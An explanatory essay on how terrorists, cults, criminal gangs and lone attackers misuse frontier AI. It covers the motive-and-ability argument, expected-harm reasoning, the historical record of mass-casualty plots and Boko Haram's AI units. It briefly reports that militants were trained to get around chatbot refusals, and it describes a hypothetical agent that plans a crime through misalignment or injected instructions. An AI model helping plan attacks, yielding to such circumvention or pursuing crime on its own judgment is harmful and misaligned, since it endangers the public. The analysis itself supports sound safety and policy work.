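# Powerful AI in the hands of terrorists and lone attackers: the misuse risk and the safeguards against it

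## Who might misuse powerful AI, and for what?

Non-state actors misuse artificial intelligence (AI) when they deliberately use it to cause harm. These actors are people or groups without government backing, such as terrorist organisations, cults, criminal gangs and individuals planning attacks alone. Discussion centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities are useful to students and engineers, but they could also help someone prepare a fraud or a massacre.

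Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated the category of weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks for the next five years. These ratings are opinions, and the category includes weapons used by armies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists misuse and crime among today's most pressing concerns because they already cause tangible harm. People disagree about whether a few dangerous users justify restricting a tool that millions use, and part of the disagreement is about who the dangerous users are and what they lack.

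### The actors

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compares possible attackers on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The detail matters because two attackers who both look "moderately capable" may want quite different things from an AI.

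A lone actor is one person who plans and carries out an attack without belonging to an organisation that directs it. The motive may be a grudge against an employer, a school or the world, or a political cause adopted from a distance. Money is rarely the obstacle. Zhang estimates that the 2010 stabbing of the British member of parliament Stephen Timms cost the attacker about $75 at most. Lone actors usually lack skill, and colleagues who could supply it. Zhang describes an exception, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has less than $1,000, several months to spend and access to a shared university laboratory. This person already knows the science and would mainly want help with planning and logistics.

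An organised terrorist group such as ISIS has a political programme and may also be trying to hold territory or survive a military campaign against it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of sabotage against AI systems, lists these aims together. The group's members can divide the work, recover from failures and train successors. Still, most terrorist operations have been cheap. Nearly all of the forty Western European plots from 1994 to 2013 in Zhang's data cost less than $50,000, and even the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about one in five took ten days or less to prepare, while a quarter took more than nine months. A group with leaders and territory could also lose them, and *AI Integrity* counts the risk of retaliation among the constraints on such a group.

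Cults are rarer and can be far better funded. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme. That is more than seventy times the cost of the 11 September attacks and comparable to the budget of a small state programme. A doomsday cult may also want mass death for its own sake, in which case it is not restrained, as political groups can be, by the need to keep supporters. Zhang warns that few such cases are on record, so conclusions about them depend heavily on one.

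Criminal gangs want money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a typical small gang as about ten people with around $1 million in resources. Some members specialise in breaking into networks, others in negotiating with victims or laundering the proceeds. Zhang gives the example of a five-person gang that is fairly skilled with AI but knows little about its target and wants a payoff within a week. The gang would use an AI to fill in the missing knowledge. *AI Integrity* argues that financially motivated groups have little reason to sabotage AI systems because the returns are poor. By the same reasoning, a gang is unlikely to use a biological weapon.

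AI companies mostly picture attackers at the less skilled end of this range, at least for weapons of mass destruction. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert", OpenAI's to novices with a basic technical background, and Anthropic's to people with undergraduate science degrees, although Anthropic also considers teams backed by experts. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. A safety test in which second-year students play the attacker measures very little about what a radicalised microbiologist could do with AI.

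Governments also misuse AI, but they pose a different problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups and state propaganda institutions as well as financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. But governments have their own scientists, and Zhang observes that experts need only marginal help from an AI. A government may also be able to train its own frontier model, which costs more than $10 million and would not be subject to other companies' safeguards. Treaties and sanctions can influence states but hardly affect lone attackers. This distinction is weaker for poorer states. Zhang notes that in February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

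### The kinds of misuse

The possible harms range from everyday crime to catastrophe. Propagandists and recruiters can use AI to produce persuasive writing in any quantity and hold a separate conversation with each reader. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by an international team, found that in experiments AI often changes people's views at least as well as non-expert humans do, though there is little evidence yet from outside the laboratory. Cloned voices and faked video help with fundraising and fraud by letting a scammer pose as a relative or a company director. AI also reduces the time and prior knowledge needed to plan a conventional attack, meaning one with guns, knives, vehicles or explosives, according to *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability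 Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In cyberattacks, AI can find flaws in software and write malicious code. Concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is mainly about chemical and biological ones. AI can gather scattered technical information and help solve problems in laboratory work, but equipment, controlled materials and practical skill remain obstacles.

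Attackers have mostly used AI to speed up work they were doing anyway. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, a 2026 paper that reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that novel attacks were rare. But it also records a change. The first documented case of an AI carrying out an entire ransomware operation, an attack that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, occurred in July 2026. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues knew of no cyberattack that an AI had conducted from start to finish.

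### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse, in which an AI does what a harmful user wants, differs from misalignment, in which it acts against the intention of its user or developer. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a misused system may function exactly as its designers intended, and the danger comes from the person using it. Misuse also doesn't require a very advanced system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

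Misuse and misalignment can look alike from the outside. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that plans a crime and hires people to carry out the parts, each of whom may know only a fragment of the plan. The agent's user may have wanted the crime, or the agent may be misaligned and have arrived at the crime while pursuing some other task. An outsider may also have misused the agent by slipping hostile instructions into the material it was reading. An investigator who knew only about the crime could not tell which had happened, yet the remedies differ. Training the agent to follow its user more faithfully would help if the agent was misaligned, but would make the problem worse if the user wanted the crime.

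Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that progress on alignment makes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work, easier to misuse. In the narrow technical sense, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. If those people have malicious goals, an aligned AGI will pursue them effectively. A misaligned AGI is dangerous for other reasons, but it is a poor tool for an attacker because nobody can rely on it to carry out a plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that the same tradeoff may exist in present-day systems, with less at stake on both sides.

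The phrase "designers or users" matters because the two usually want the same thing, but not when a user asks for help with a weapon. A model that puts its developer's rules above its user's wishes can refuse and still be aligned with the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment without added misuse risk is possible in principle, but they judge that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk. They reason from how the techniques work and do not measure the size of the effect, but their reasoning does explain why a company cannot assume that an obedient model is safe.

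### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A company can do more about a harmful user when its model runs on its own computers. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called "weights", that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can monitor those requests, restrict what the model will do, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model in private, and nobody can recall it. Researchers and small firms value that freedom. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. If that pattern holds, people will fairly soon be able to download models that can do what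 only hosted models can do today.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with serious harm. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as refusal training, which trains it to decline harmful requests. Others are added around the model. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones, and vetted access limits sensitive capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without the surrounding safeguards and can train it not to refuse.

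Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means open to them, such as web search. It depends on the person as well as the model, so the same model may transform what a novice can do while adding little for a specialist. Researchers and companies measure it differently. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. Anthropic's threat reports use the word for the additional harm an attacker caused in a real operation because they had AI. Studies are easier to control but further from an actual attack than the reports' measure, which relies on an estimate of what the attacker would have managed without AI.

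The hardest term to apply is "dual-use", which describes anything useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Engineers can use a program that finds software flaws to repair them, but thieves can use it to exploit them. Knowledge of how viruses spread can help vaccine researchers as well as someone planning a biological attack. A safeguard that blocked every question in such fields would stop many honest users for each dangerous one, while a looser safeguard depends on inferring a stranger's purpose from a few lines of text.

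### Origins of the concern

Early writing on AI safety dealt mainly with accidents caused by badly chosen goals or designs with unforeseen consequences. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers intentional malice instead, and lists eleven kinds of people and institutions that might create a malevolent AI. The list begins with militaries, governments and corporations, followed by villains bent on world domination, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking death, psychopaths seeking fame, and criminals. It ends with people who deny that AI is risky and AI safety researchers who need to justify their funding. The paper mentions terrorists in passing but does not list them separately.

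The list reads like brainstorming, and Pistono and Yampolskiy called it far from comprehensive. They did not estimate how many such people exist or how capable they are. They focused mostly on people who would build a dangerous AI, while the later debate is mostly about people who would use an AI someone else built. They argued that secret, proprietary code suits anyone with bad intentions. But they also anticipated the later debate by conceding that openly distributed AI might let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, which they did not know how to prevent.

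Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out a framework that sorted the threats into digital security, physical security and political security, the last of which included propaganda and state surveillance. It covered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, civil society groups and the AI company OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic.

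Brundage and colleagues' central argument was economic. Attackers have long had to trade quantity against quality. A fraudster can send the same crude email to a million people, or study one victim and write a convincing message, which takes skilled labour. Once an AI can do that labour cheaply and copies of it can run in parallel, attackers face less of a trade-off. More people can afford the attack, repeat it more often, and target victims who were once not worth the trouble. Brundage and colleagues added that attackers may be more willing to act when they are anonymous and far from the victim. They also saw no easy way for researchers to avoid the problem, because AI is dual-use in the same way as human intelligence.

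In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, though they cautioned that an outsider might not be able to tell AI from human work or simple automation. Many of their illustrations involved drones and robots, and none involved a chatbot that could teach its user virology. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, frontier AI developers and the British and American government teams that assess AI risks now treat a major act of AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorism as a credible concern.

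## Why would a few dangerous users justify restricting an AI that millions use?

Nearly everyone who uses an AI model has no wish to hurt anybody. The case for restricting the model anyway rests on an argument about motive and ability that is older than chatbots:

1. Nobody can deliberately cause mass harm without both the motive and the ability.
2. Very few people have both, because those with the ability rarely have the motive.
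3. A capable enough AI would supply the ability to people who lack it.
4. Among millions of users, some have the motive.
5. The AI should therefore withhold that particular ability, even though most people who ask about it are harmless.

### Joy, Bostrom and Amodei

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, while chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. He expected that with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Engineered organisms can also copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. One of Joy's friends had survived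 a bomb sent by Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, and Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person in this "easy nukes" world could destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city. There is a small chance that any given person would want to destroy a city, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so in a large enough population somebody almost certainly will.

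Bostrom calls people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if they would suffer greatly for it, the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million fits this description. He offers no survey or crime data to support the figure, so it is best read as an assumption. If it were right, and users were typical of the population, an AI service with 100 million users would have at least 100 such users.

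Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help much. If a technology is so destructive that one willing person is enough, going from 8,000 willing people to 4,000 changes little. Allowing for uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be, he estimates that halving the number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Punishment has a similar weakness, since some of these people do not care whether the police catch them, so the remaining option is to limit their ability to do harm.

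In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggesting that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A "disturbed loner" may have the motive but can probably manage a school shooting at most. A powerful AI would break this correlation by raising the loner to the expert's level. Amodei worries that it could do this without revealing any secrets, by guiding an average person through a complicated process for weeks or months and helping them recover from mistakes, much as a support technician helps someone with a broken computer.

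Amodei's company sells the technology he describes and benefits if people think its models are both powerful and carefully guarded. But his argument does not depend on his authority, because researchers can test how much present models help a novice, and history offers some evidence about how often the same person has both the motive and the ability.

### Attempts, success and severity

The argument becomes easier to examine when the risk is split into parts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard formula from risk assessment:

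**Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity**

Attempts are the number of attacks people try in a given period. The chance of success applies to each attempt, and severity is the harm a successful attack does.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that non-state actors attempt two mass-casualty attacks a year, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Over ten years, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one success. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, there would be 40 attempts at 2% each, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 55%. Doubling only one of the two would raise it to 33%.

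The calculation treats the attempts as independent, although a group can learn from its own failures and from other people's. It also shows why small changes in the success rate matter, even though they are hard to notice. After the doubling, 98 attempts in 100 still fail, and someone watching for a year or two would probably see no difference.

Whether a restriction is justified depends on how severe the attacks it is meant to prevent could be. At the original rates, and with the same number of attackers, attacks that each kill ten people would cause an average of 0.2 deaths a year, while attacks that each kill a million would cause an average of 20,000. The formula leaves out what honest users lose when a model refuses them, so a company or government must weigh that separately. Refusing a few questions about making pandemic viruses is much easier to justify than refusing every question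 about chemistry or knives.

Bostrom similarly imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make a weapon of mass destruction in a year. If the weapon were one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease able to kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

How much AI changes each term is uncertain. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning is likely to increase both attempts and the chance of success, but that an increase in severity is only a realistic possibility, because physical obstacles remain. These judgements are about direction, and they assume that attackers can get capable models. Amodei does suggest a size, writing that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements indicated that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. In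 the illustration, tripling the chance of success alone would raise the ten-year figure from 18% to 46%.

Different measures reduce different terms:

| Measure | Term it mainly reduces | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Chance of success | The attacker has to manage without the model's help |
| Vetted access | Chance of success | Strangers cannot use the most sensitive capabilities |
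| Monitoring accounts and alerting the police | Attempts and chance of success | Some people are afraid to try, and police stop others before they act |
| Controls on materials, including checks on orders for synthetic genes | Chance of success | The attacker has a plan but cannot get what it calls for |
| Early detection of disease, vaccines and protective equipment | Severity | Fewer people die when an attack succeeds |
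| Helping people leave violent movements | Attempts | Fewer people want to attack |

Refusals may also reduce attempts, since some people will give up if they cannot get help. But a safeguard on an AI can remove only the danger that the AI added. In the illustration, a perfect safeguard would lower the ten-year figure from 55% back to 18%. It would achieve less if the attacker could get the same help from another model.

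Reducing the severity of an attack has the advantage of working against any attacker, with or without AI. Amodei favours this approach but expects limited results in biology, because a disease spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise very quickly. He therefore regards prevention as the main defence for now.

### The record of mass-casualty weapons

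Peter Bergen, an American national security analyst, reviewed the history of terrorists and weapons of mass destruction for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in September 2026 and found a long series of failures and small successes. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who showed him a sketch of a bomb, but al-Qaeda had probably obtained nothing more than radioactive waste. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off several chlorine bombs. According to the officer who led the CIA's operations against the network, the explosions caused the deaths, not the chlorine.

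Islamic State, the group that grew out of that branch, had much greater resources. It had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's. Between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas, but only at relatively low concentrations. Bergen also describes would-be attackers in Britain, Germany and India who tried to make the poison ricin or had gathered material for it, but none of them used it.

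Aum Shinrikyo is the hardest case to dismiss. The cult recruited scientists and had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars. Its attack on a crowded, enclosed subway injured hundreds of people and killed 13 by Bergen's count or 14 by Amodei's. Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher, had expertise and access to secure laboratories. The FBI concluded that he alone was responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years.

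Amodei cites these three cases as rare examples of people who had both the motive and the ability. They do suggest that such people are unusual, but they fit less well with the idea that mass murderers mainly lack expertise. Ivins and Aum's scientists had a great deal of it, yet killed far fewer people than the worst mass shootings. Amodei replies that none of them used a contagious agent, because making or obtaining one was beyond even them. If he is right, an AI that gave people this ability would matter a great deal to someone with Aum's money and staff, but a loner would still lack the laboratory. Kempkey and colleagues point out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle, because attackers also need materials and organisation.

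Kaczynski may be a better example of who would benefit from an AI's help. He was intelligent and patient, worked alone and avoided capture for nearly two decades, but he wasn't trained in biology. Amodei believes that models without safeguards are approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in another science produce a biological weapon. Such a person is much rarer than an angry loner, but would also need much less help from the AI.

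Education and the prospect of a good career also do not always keep capable people from mass murder. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the attackers had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. These attacks were among the most successful, so the sample is not typical, and engineers do not have a virologist's training.

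Exaggerating the danger has also led to deaths. After 2001, senior American officials became preoccupied with the idea of terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction, and Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give such weapons to al-Qaeda, but he had none. According to Bergen, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

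Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier groups could not. He points to 16 new viruses, announced in August 2026, that Stanford scientists designed and made with an AI program. He also finds the present warnings more credible because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. His forecast has weaker support than his history. The Stanford viruses were not pathogens, and he acknowledges that such work requires special laboratories. The company heads know their products well, but they have commercial reasons to describe them as powerful.

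### Would attackers want these weapons?

A terrorist group that has rifles and explosives has little reason to gamble on biological weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology. A failed experiment wastes scarce money, exposes members to the police and embarrasses the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. These weapons can also kill more people than exotic ones. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, around ten times as many as Ivins had killed with anthrax.

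Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view of Islamic State in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), a study for the Hudson Institute. Violent groups typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and already on sale. Their first experiments often go badly, and they use the technology effectively only after a period of refinement. Much of what they learn is practical skill that written instructions do not convey. When many of Islamic State's engineers died in the battle for Mosul, its vehicle bombs got worse.

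Most groups also do not want a plague, which could kill their own supporters too. CSIS makes an exception for cults and for people who hate society as a whole and want it to collapse, whom the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists".

This objection is persuasive about the typical terrorist, who prefers familiar weapons. That preference reduces the number of attempts with unfamiliar weapons, but does not affect what happens if a cult or a nihilist makes one. Groups that prefer familiar weapons may also adopt AI quickly, because chatbots are cheap, simple and commercially available. The same habits that keep a group away from biological weapons may lead it to use AI for the shootings and bombings it already knows. CSIS expects a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers. Familiar methods can also cause disaster when combined in a new way, as aircraft hijacking and suicide attack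 were on 11 September.

Amodei thinks the best objection, though people rarely raise it, is that attackers may never use a model that could in principle help them. Disturbed people are often erratic, and a biological attack would take months of patient work even with an AI's guidance. It might also infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He concedes that motive and ability may fail to combine.

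Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and some terrorists are patient, including the hijackers of 11 September. Zhang's data supports him, since a quarter of the American plots involved long preparation. Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the total risk over several years and millions of people. A lack of motive or patience therefore prevents some attempts, but not all. This protection may also weaken as AI improves, because attackers will need less patience if an agent does more of the work.

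### Failed predictions and missing trends

Critics also doubt the argument's assumptions about how technology develops. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of tunnel vision for following a technology forward as if nothing around it would respond. In 1940 a physicist predicted household nuclear power and cars with tiny reactors, and in 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. Politics, costs, protest and engineering problems kept the number to about 100. Biotechnology companies met similar resistance in the late 1990s, when protesters, regulators and consumers turned against genetically modified food.

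Brown and Duguid were right that society can slow a technology down. But safeguards are one way society does this, so their point is a poor reason to do without them. Their nuclear examples also concern products that never became practical, whereas people already use AI models on a huge scale.

In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked for data showing that small groups and individuals were becoming more destructive, and wrote that he had never seen any. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone could kill no more people in 2012 than 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. The deadliest weapons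 had become far more powerful, but they required large support teams.

Joy's warning would have been much easier to believe if small actors had been growing steadily deadlier for centuries. The lack of such a trend suggests that new technology does not automatically empower killers, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. Sandberg's explanation was that powerful weapons require teams of skilled people. The fear about AI is that it could replace some of those people, and data from before 2018 cannot show whether it will.

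### From withholding knowledge to watching everyone

Bostrom's reasoning leads to mass surveillance, which many people would not want. He calls censorship at best a stopgap, because other people will eventually rediscover the withheld information. If the materials are also easy to get, the remaining option is to catch people as they prepare. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

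Bostrom thinks that a world containing an "easy nukes" technology might need such a system, but he does not recommend building it. He says it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and he leaves the overall balance open. He adds that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is the expected-harm argument at its most extreme, where the potential harm is so severe that almost any restriction seems small by comparison.

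Surveillance could make the danger worse. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, because oppression creates some of its members. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. Heavy surveillance could radicalise more people, which would seem to call for still more surveillance. Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies in advance and draw people away from violent ideologies. He illustrates the mechanism with a novel and offers no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. CSIS similarly warns that AI surveillance systems built for counterterrorism could become tools of political control.

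Restricting what an AI will teach is far milder than Bostrom's panopticon. A model can decline to explain how to make a weapon without identifying the user or intruding on the rest of their life. The difference is less clear when a provider reads conversations for signs of an attack and reports people to the police. Someone can consistently accept refusals on a few subjects and reject that kind of monitoring, but the expected-harm formula does not determine where restrictions should stop.

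### Estimating something that has hardly happened

These disputes would be easier to settle if anyone knew the real numbers, but there are too few cases of mass-casualty attacks with unconventional weapons to estimate them. Suppose that 20 attempts have all failed. That would be unsurprising if each had a 1% chance of success, or a one-in-a-million chance, and it would still happen about one time in twenty if the chance were 14%. The same record is therefore consistent with very different estimates, and a change in technology makes it a doubtful guide.

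Broekaert and Clarke distinguish shocks that analysts can foresee from "Black Swans", extreme events that nobody forecasts and whose probability nobody can compute. They consider an AI-assisted attack with CBRN weapons foreseeable but unlikely. They also recall that many analysts dismissed early warnings about terrorist drones because they pictured large military aircraft, which American air power could easily shoot down, but Islamic State adapted small drones instead.

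However, uncertainty does not justify assuming the worst. Hanson points out that extreme but unlikely scenarios exist on both sides. More control could prevent one catastrophe but cause another, such as a lasting tyranny, and nobody can estimate either risk well. Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. He wants governments to start with limited rules and go further only as the evidence improves, although he thinks targeted laws on biological weapons may be justified soon.

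When the probabilities are this uncertain, it matters how much a precaution burdens people and whether anyone can undo it. A company can loosen its AI's refusal rules next month if they turn out to block too many students and researchers. But nobody could reverse the invasion of Iraq, and a government that had built a mass surveillance system might not want to dismantle it.

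## How have terrorist groups and lone attackers used AI so far?

Terrorists have mostly used AI to make propaganda. Since about 2023, some have also used chatbots to prepare attacks, usually ones involving the kinds of weapons they already had. Evidence for this comes mainly from interviews with former members of one movement in Nigeria and from police and court files on individuals in Europe and North America.

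### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria and the surrounding Lake Chad region. The conflict there has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of ISIS's global network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the movement for almost ten years, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions and published her findings in July 2026. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, which covers African security.

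The former members told Juelich that both factions had created special units to work with AI. ASIS International reports that each unit had between five and 20 people. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the units put questions to chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed their questions to a commander or the AI unit and waited for an answer.

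Much of the expertise came from abroad. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives brought laptops to ISWAP's camps and taught selected commanders how to use chatbots, including how to get around refusals. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. A former commander who attended a session in 2023 or 2024 recalled dozens of men watching a big screen, where he first saw OpenAI's logo (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). JAS got its own trainers from other jihadist contacts.

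Interviewees said they used AI at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, the units used it to identify captured military equipment, fix faulty weapons, work on explosives and plan tactics. During the fighting they asked it what to change, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. Some former members said AI had also helped them build better armed drones.

It is hard to tell how much of this depended on AI. One former fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that AI had helped it learn that sending 20 was sometimes better. The commanders might have learned the same lesson from the 60 deaths alone. More worryingly, former members said that AI's advice had made their bombs more powerful. If they are right, AI made ordinary attacks more severe as well as more likely to succeed. But the networks that brought the AI training have also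 long spread weapons skills between armed groups, so human instructors may explain some of the improvement. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it.

Trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases were holding up ISWAP's attacks. Members of the faction had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, so they asked an AI how to do it. Eighteen fighters died in the training that followed and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. After more practice, "the next time we attacked, we could jump", a former member told Juelich, as quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report by the news agency AFP.

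The fighters got the idea for the jumps from a film, an explanation from AI, and the skill from practice. Although they had AI's advice, 18 riders died by trial and error, more than two for each one who learned to jump. A commander who could accept those losses had still found a way over the trenches. Another former fighter, however, told Juelich that AI reduced this kind of risk: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

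ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has obtained CBRN weapons, although some former members said their group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Juelich thinks governments and companies have concentrated too much on catastrophic weapons and should look at the "operational middle ground", where AI answers everyday questions for people who are already fighting. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) similarly argues that Western governments and companies have hardly any integrated assessment of how terrorists might use frontier models.

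### Checking the former fighters' accounts

Two months before Juelich's study appeared, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) that many of the feared uses were still hypothetical. They cited the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who had observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) and thought they had no operational need for it. A GNET analysis published in June 2025 described African terrorist groups' use of AI as having "little sophistication". The only use by ISWAP that it mentioned was editing videos and written messages.

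Juelich's interviews contradict this picture. The findings differ because researchers had mostly studied what jihadists posted on internet forums and messaging channels, which shows their propaganda but not the questions a commander asks a chatbot in a camp. The failure to find operational use online was therefore weak evidence that it did not exist.

Interviews have weaknesses too. The 27 people had left the movement and agreed to talk, so they are not a random sample, and nobody can calculate from their interviews what share of Boko Haram's attacks involved AI. Some may have exaggerated to seem important, or played down their own part. They were recalling events from a year or more earlier. A former fighter may also sincerely believe that a chatbot improved a bomb without knowing what else the bomb-maker had changed. The AI companies' chat records could settle some of these points where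 somebody can identify the fighters' user accounts.

The accounts are fairly credible on the existence of the units and the training. Judging by the numbers, Juelich spoke to most people more than once, which gave her a chance to notice contradictions. Members of two rival factions described similar units and similar training. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. The claims about bigger explosions and fewer losses are less certain, because the speaker would have to know what caused the improvement.

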